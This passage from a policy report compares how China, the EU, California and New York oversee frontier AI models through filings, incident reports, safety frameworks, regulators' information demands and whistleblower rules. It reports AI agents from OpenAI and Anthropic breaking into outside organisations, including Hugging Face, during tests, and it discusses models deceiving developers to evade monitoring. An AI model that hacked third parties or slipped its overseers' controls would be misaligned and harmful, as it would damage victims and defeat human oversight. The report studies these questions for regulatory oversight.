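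While a service is in use, the standard requires providers to monitor user inputs continuously for attacks on the model, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and fix the safety problems they find. Providers therefore have a duty to look for illegal content as well as report it, though the duty to look comes from a recommended standard. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Several of those developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

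### A service that changes its model

Suppose a company has registered a chatbot built on its own model, and on Monday 9 March 2026 it switches the chatbot to a larger model it also trained. The test results in this example are invented.

The standard calls for a new in-house safety assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define the word. Replacing the whole model would presumably count. In the checks by people and by software, 93 percent of the new model's answers are acceptable, which is enough to pass. It wrongly refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 4 percent, which is within the limit. But it refuses only 282 of the 300 questions it should reject, or 94 percent. This is three refusals short of the pass mark, so the model does not comply and the company has to retrain and retest it. The standard requires the company to keep a record of the assessment but not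 to send it to the CAC.

The 2022 provisions separately require a change notice within ten working days if the filed information has changed. Counting from the day after the switch, that period ends on Monday 23 March. The original filing included a self-assessment report on the old model. That report no longer describes the service, so a cautious company would update it. A company that had only retrained its model, keeping the same name and algorithm type, could argue that its filed information had not changed, so even a large change in the model's abilities might not require a notice.

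Officials could test the new model after they receive the notice, but neither the 2022 provisions nor the interim measures require them to. The new model may therefore reach users after only the company's own assessment, even if officials tested the old one in several rounds.

The company might instead drop its own model and call another company's registered model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, full filing is for models a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself, so the chatbot could then qualify for the lighter application route. The chatbot would also depend on its supplier's updates, since one change to a widely used model can alter every application that calls it.

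### Cybersecurity incidents

A separate duty covers cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's incident-reporting measures, issued in September 2025 and in effect since 1 November, apply to all network operators, including companies that run AI services online. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the underlying duties already existed in other laws and that the measures set out how to classify and report incidents.

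Operators must report incidents graded "relatively large" or higher. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of an incident involving the personal information of more than one million citizens. Operators must report serious incidents within an hour of discovering them, according to the press report *China slaps 1-hour deadline on reporting serious cyber incidents* (Dissent, 2025).

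Under China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, an AI company would probably have to report a leak of two million users' chat histories, but probably not a chatbot conversation that gave one user working instructions for a cyberattack. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* describes reportable events as those that harm networks, information systems, data or business applications and also damage the country, society or the economy. If the user carried out the attack, it would harm the victim's network while the AI company's own systems kept working normally. If the company discovered that the user was acting illegally, it would still have to report under the interim measures, but without the one-hour deadline.

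### How far the regime covers dangerous capabilities

Content is comparatively easy to test because a reviewer can read an answer and decide whether it breaks a rule. The standard has no equivalent test for whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon or act outside its operators' control. A question about weapons could fall under the standard's headings on national security or illegal content, but a refusal would show only that the safeguards worked on that wording. It would reveal little about what the model could do once someone got past them. The software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified for Amazon's researchers do not directly match any of the 31 risks.

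This follows from the regime's purpose. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that the government's top priority is keeping control of information, and finds that providers have lighter upfront duties for other risks.

Some people in China want broader testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study led by its two named authors for the World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, when the potential harms are widespread and hard to reverse. The study had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but it is not a statement of government policy and its recommendations are not binding.

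### Changes and enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, a law firm's survey of the rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), concluded that China's system for regulating AI had largely taken shape. New measures on AI services that imitate human interaction came into force in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC also announced that seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones had completed registration. For models on a user's own device, the security standard calls for safety logs that the device can upload when it goes online or export locally. Also in July, the national planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law.

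The CAC acts against AI products already on the market. In February it took action against false information spread without AI labels, according to that month's Merits & Tree bulletin. In July it reported the first results of a wider campaign against abuses of AI applications. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the CAC. These totals do not separate registered services from unregistered ones, or failures to report from forbidden content. They are good evidence that the CAC polices what users see, though they are weak evidence that it checks whether registered providers update their filings or report what they find.

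## European Union: continuing reports on models with systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has no equivalent of Chinese registration, so a company can launch a general-purpose AI model in the EU without permission from any authority. But the Act gives providers of the most capable models legally binding duties that last as long as the model is on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

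### Notification without approval

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, and it presumes that models above its compute threshold have such risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. The legislators' reason, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers plan training runs and reserve computing power well in advance.

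A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not carry systemic risk, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The provider does not have to wait for an answer before launch. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself, but it first has to find out about it.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models of every size to keep technical documentation up to date, give it to the AI Office on request, inform the companies that build on the model, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act* lists both sets of duties.

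The Article 55 duties still apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. The American voluntary framework, by contrast, does not cover open models. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* finds that it left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

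### The safety framework

The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how often a provider should reassess a model and what it should send to the AI Office. Article 55 specifies neither. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Its chapter on safety and security, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

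A signatory first writes a safety framework describing how it manages risk across its models. The framework must cover four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each danger, the company defines risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do now. The company also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. This gives the AI Office some warning, though it relies on the company's own forecast.

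The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Every 12 months the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and record each departure and the reason for it. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing, for instance because a safeguard has weakened or another company's similar model has caused an incident. The company sends the Office the updated framework, but the chapter does not require it to send the review, so officials who want to read about the departures may have to ask for it.

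### The model report and its updates

The framework covers the whole company, whereas a model report normally covers one model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also describes its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The evidence includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only flattering examples, although the company still draws the samples itself.

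The Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version at once and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. Customers may therefore have the model for three weeks before the Office sees the full report.

The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The chapter gives five examples:

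- one of the conditions named in the original report has come about;
- the model's abilities have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people use the model differently, or companies have built it into new kinds of product;
- a serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new research or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

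This duty to report changes is much broader than the Chinese one. It also covers events outside the company's control, such as an incident at a competitor.

If the company changes the model enough to require an update, it must reassess the risks and complete the new report before customers receive the change. Anthropic made no promise to tell the US government when it relaxes the classifier on Fable 5, but under the Code, a relaxation that materially undermined the case for the model's safety would require a reassessment and a report. When the need for an update arises in other ways, the chapter requires only that the company complete it within "a reasonable amount of time". The company has five business days after signing off on an update to give it to the Office, so even a deliberate change can reach customers before officials read about it.

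A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is no more capable or risky than one the company has already assessed. A missing update may therefore mean a lapse or a legitimate exception, and the chapter does not require the company to tell the Office which exception it is using.

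### Monitoring, outside evaluators and records

Besides these reports, the Code requires companies to monitor the model after release. The chapter lists eleven possible methods, including rewards for people who find flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of activity logs, and searches of social media and known malware. Companies must take the list into account but don't have to use any particular method. A company that sells its own products built on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

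Outside evaluators have a role before and after release. Before release, a company must get qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

After release, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. The evaluators should also see its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, and get a version with as few safeguards as possible. This last version shows what the model could do if someone got past its refusals. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

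The company still chooses the selection criteria and the number of evaluators. A company that admitted two evaluators could claim to comply, and the Office would have to argue that two was too few. The OpenAI incidents illustrate the separate issue of how much access reviewers get in practice.

Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years after release and incident records for at least five. The drafters' reason is that, by the time a company learns of an incident, its systems may have overwritten the relevant information.

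### Providers that have not signed

Meta has declined to sign the Code, but Articles 53 and 55 still bind it. It has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes signing as a way to obtain a presumption of compliance, so a non-signatory has to make its case without one.

Reporting deadlines are also less certain for a company that has not signed the Code. Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the deadlines in days come from the Code. A non-signatory that reported a cyberattack after eight days could argue that the delay was reasonable, though the argument might fail. A signatory would have missed the five-day limit it had accepted. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office expects providers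 to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way, so in practice the Code serves as a benchmark for all providers.

The Commission can fine a signatory for breaching the Act. The Code is not law, even for signatories, but breaking a commitment in it would be evidence of a breach of the Act.

### Deadlines for incident reports

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, and the later deadlines are the same for every kind.

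| Kind of harm | First report | Follow-up reports while unresolved | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | At least every 4 weeks | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | At least every 4 weeks | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Death of a person | 10 days | At least every 4 weeks | Within 60 days of resolution |
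| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | At least every 4 weeks | Within 60 days of resolution |

California, by comparison, generally allows 15 days. The EU periods run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they put no limit on how long an incident can go undiscovered. A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The chapter permits later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

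In this invented example, a customer's AI agent, running on a signatory's model, breaks into a medical supplier's network and copies patient records.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22 February | The agent copies the records | None yet, because the provider does not know |
| Wednesday 3 March | The supplier sends the provider logs that point to its model | The five-day period starts, on a cautious reading |
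| Monday 8 March | The investigation is under way | First report due |
| Friday 12 March | The provider's engineers confirm that the agent used the model | None |
| Monday 5 April | The weakness is still open | Follow-up report due |
| Friday 23 April | The provider closes the weakness and completes its other corrective measures | The 60-day period starts |
| Tuesday 22 June | The provider has finished its analysis | Final report due |

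The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. The provider also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. The provider can leave out facts it does not yet have if it records that they are missing. The root cause analysis can follow.

A less cautious provider might argue that it became "aware" of its model's involvement only on 12 March, when its engineers confirmed it. The first report would then be due on 17 March, nine days later than otherwise. The duty also covers suspected cases, which favours the earlier date, but the wording leaves some room for the argument. The provider also judges when the incident is resolved, which determines when the final 60 days begin.

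If the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a hospital's operations, the first report would have been due by 5 March. If the supplier's defences had stopped the agent, the provider would not have had to file an incident report, because a near miss has no deadline of its own. The provider might still have had to update its model report.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, without waiting for the provider to report anything. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

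Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the Office of such a risk by issuing a "qualified alert", which must describe the facts and the reasons for concern (*Article 90, EU AI Act*). This gives the Office a source of information besides the provider, although the experts must first learn of the problem.

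Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can take a model off the market even though there is no permit to revoke, and this power has a clearer legal basis than the US Commerce Department's use of export law.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine under Article 101 at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* specifies that the higher figure applies. The percentage therefore sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with about $14,000 for failing to update a Chinese algorithm filing.

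In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the maximum fine is the upper limit on S. If reporting an incident would cost this provider €6 million, and it expected the full fine for concealment, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of detection exceeded 2 percent. If it expected a fine of only €30 million, that threshold would rise to 20 percent. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these provisions, so companies have little basis for estimating the fine they would face.

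### Information requests since August 2026

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that the first requests had been sent (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says they went out on 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend of Virkkunen's public announcement and may just be the date the news came out.

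The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq describes requests to model providers separately, as binding demands under Article 91, so a reply was probably mandatory despite the title.

One group of requests covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and went to developers including those of some of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required training summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the same figure for all the requests together.

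By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. If Mondaq's account is right, many of the replies were about copyright instead, and not all of the companies have answered questions about dangerous capabilities. The Commission has not named the companies, and sending a request does not mean it has found a breach.

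The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These could make the office more likely to detect problems without adding inspectors, because people who already know of them can now report them directly.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

In October 2026, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Citing the same report, Constantin (2026) adds in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

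The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover incidents during testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but argues that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official cites the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example.

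On that reading, the Act covers a company's precautions during testing only after they have failed. The Code goes further, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so this promise may be unenforceable wherever the research exemption applies.

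In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading would apply the Act to more of a company's internal research than the official's account does. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or required measures under Article 93.

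### Thresholds that providers set themselves

Even where the Act clearly applies, companies write many of the standards the Office uses to judge them. Martino Lena objects that the Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Providers decide what counts as safe, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and she argues that they often present these decisions as technical when they are value judgements.

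One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This guards against underestimating the model but sometimes overestimates it. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but objects that nothing required OpenAI to identify it as a choice, and that another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same behaviour.

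The risk tiers raise the same difficulty. Suppose one company sets its cyberattack tier at breaking into a small firm's network, and another sets it at breaking into a well-defended bank. A model that could do only the first would need stronger safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies could offer a justification. The Code also requires a safety margin and state-of-the-art testing, but neither would make the two tiers equal.

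The drafters left this room because they consider the best methods for making models safe to be still evolving, and they want the Office to recognise new methods that achieve equal or better results. A fixed number can also go out of date quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that its duties would fall on about 5 to 15 providers, but warned in 2025 that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

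The Office can also test models itself under Article 92 instead of accepting a provider's tests. It could give both companies' models the same cyberattack tasks and compare the results. It could also compare all signatories' tiers, because it receives their frameworks and model reports, of which the public may see only summaries.

These powers answer much of the objection about evidence, but they don't establish how much risk is acceptable. If the AI Office found that a model could break into a small firm's network, it would still have to explain why the second company's higher tier was inadequate, and it would have no published threshold of its own to cite.

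Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Each provider would record its decision and reasons at each point, and the Office would not prescribe the answers. This would make outliers easier to find and fit the Code's flexible approach. A company could still give a weak reason, so the Office would need staff who could recognise one.

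The supply of such people may be the tighter limit. In their 2025 statement, the lead drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for changes to its recruitment rules. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

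## California and New York: incident reports and risk summaries

California, like the EU, lets a developer release a frontier model without permission and set many of the standards it must meet. But California's law gives officials no power to test a model, demand a developer's records or order a recall. They rely mainly on two kinds of report that developers send to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

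California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of SB 53's text but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates a dedicated office to receive them.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A group of experts then prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and the Legislature endorsed the group's principles in SB 53.

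The experts called their approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait, so SB 53 uses reports to gather evidence for later laws.

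The Legislature notes in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that requiring disclosure rather than approval leaves companies room to experiment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does not require outside audits, which California legislators have taken up separately in SB 813 and AB 1405.

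Two people who worked on these studies have since joined companies that the law regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on both the 2025 report and the Carnegie study, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie study, is at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the Carnegie study before they moved.

### What developers publish

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

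A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework or sending the state any risk summaries. It would have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to do so, because the penalty section applies only to large developers. Singer and colleagues list which developers to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

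A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The company must follow its framework, so any voluntary promise it includes becomes enforceable. But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures. A company that never used outside evaluators could apparently say so and still comply. Companies also have a reason to write vaguely, because precise promises are easier to break.

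The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn of a weaker commitment until a month after the company adopts it.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. The report gives practical details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in a longer document, such as the system cards that many already publish. No state official has to approve or read the report before the release. The framework also explains how the developer decides whether a modification is "substantial",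 so the developer largely controls when a change requires a new report.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. SB 53 defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
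- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

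Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Suppose a terrorist got expert help with a chemical weapon from a model, and the attack killed or seriously injured 40 people. The developer would probably not have to report it, because there were too few victims and nobody lost control of the model or stole its weights. The developer would not have to report a theft of the weights either if it hurt no one. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have five days to report that theft.

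Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable without harm, and it must meet every part of the definition. Arnold and Llerena apply the definition to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. It is harder to argue that the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

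Cal OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it, but he has an interest in defending that bill, which Newsom vetoed.

Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires officials to know too much in advance, because often only the details in a report would show whether a model deceived anyone or whether an event points to greater danger. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, and add events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. Officials would then receive more reports of minor events, but Arnold and Llerena think a wide definition is reasonable when each report takes little effort.

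### What an incident report contains

A California incident report needs only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer must file it within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Amending the report later is optional, whereas signatories to the EU Code must send follow-up reports until they resolve the incident.

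Cal OES would learn from these four items that something had gone wrong, but could not easily judge how serious it was. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the Hugging Face breach left open, including how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to detect the agents, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to make developers answer such questions.

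Thin reports also make triage harder, which Singer and colleagues count among the main implementation problems. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but can choose which reports from the public to examine. A public report might come from someone who misunderstood a chatbot's answer or from a security engineer who watched an AI agent break into a network, and a few lines of description may not be enough to distinguish them.

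### Risk summaries from internal use

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

SB 53's reporting duty covers only the assessments a company has carried out, and the law sets no minimum number of assessments or standard for their thoroughness. The company's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and the company must do what the framework promises. If it promises an assessment before every internal launch, it has to carry them out, but it could instead promise assessments "where appropriate" and remain largely free to skip them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company gains by assessing less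 often or less rigorously if it must report only when it assesses and no rule sets a minimum.

The developer also writes the summary. SB 53 does not specify how long the summary must be or which results it must include, and does not give Cal OES access to the full assessment. A developer that left out its worst result might breach the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would need some reason to suspect the omission.

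The reporting schedule can determine whether Cal OES receives a risk summary before or after a model is released. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in January 2027, assesses the risks in February and releases the model in September. On the default schedule, Cal OES would receive a summary in the spring. If the developer had chosen to report every December, the summary would arrive three months after release. The Attorney General could argue in court that an annual schedule was not "reasonable", but SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to reject it.

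### Models that stay inside the company

The summaries matter because duties tied to release can fail to cover a model that the developer uses only internally. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model for months to write software or do research without publishing a transparency report on it.

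Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. The gap between internal and public models may grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. They therefore want more periodic reporting on non-public models, and minimum requirements for the assessments those reports rely on. They note that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, favours periodic reports partly because they would give companies less reason to rush an assessment before a launch. They would also give officials investigative powers and let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company would not suffer for looking hard for problems.

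OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define such an incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

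An unreleased model can already cause a reportable incident, since the form includes a question about internal use. OpenAI's proposal would add a duty to monitor and cover conduct that had not yet hurt anyone. The proposal's definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but would not clearly cover a model that escaped its test environment without attacking an outsider, or one that sabotaged its developer's systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls.

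### Who sees the reports

Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General or Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The provision allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries, and Cal OES must restrict those to staff with a specific need to know. If the agency reads the provision as a complete list of what it may share, evidence about a dangerous unreleased model could stay with officials who have no power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits on sharing in state laws because they expect the federal government to lead on national security risks.

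Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Officials do not have to give legislators the individual incident reports, and the annual report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries. If few events meet the definition of an incident, the annual report may contain little that legislators could use to improve the law.

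### Whistleblowers

Employees are a second source of information. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. For example, an engineer who had read a full risk assessment could report that the company's summary omitted the worst result, which Cal OES would struggle to discover from the summary alone.

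The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, for legitimate reasons.

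Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to the person who made a disclosure, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee has accused does not receive that disclosure. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual anonymised report on what employees have disclosed.

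### Enforcement and capacity

Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the reporting duties, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, this is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with the EU's 3 percent. If the state had a 10 percent chance of discovering a concealed incident, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. Keeping reports confidential therefore helps encourage companies to report, since bad publicity could easily cost them more than that.

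In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Because developers must follow the frameworks they publish, outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published commitments, though the Attorney General must still decide whether to sue. By September the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

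There is less public evidence on whether developers send their confidential reports. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Cal OES's web page for both kinds of report, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the filing portal but gives no figures on the reports received.

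Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) identifies the lack of a dedicated regulator for the act as a structural weakness. Instead, Cal OES receives reports, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology reviews the definitions. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Cal OES now employs at least one specialist, Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie study.

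### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. The amendments adopt California's thresholds, its four kinds of incident and most of its publication duties.

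| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
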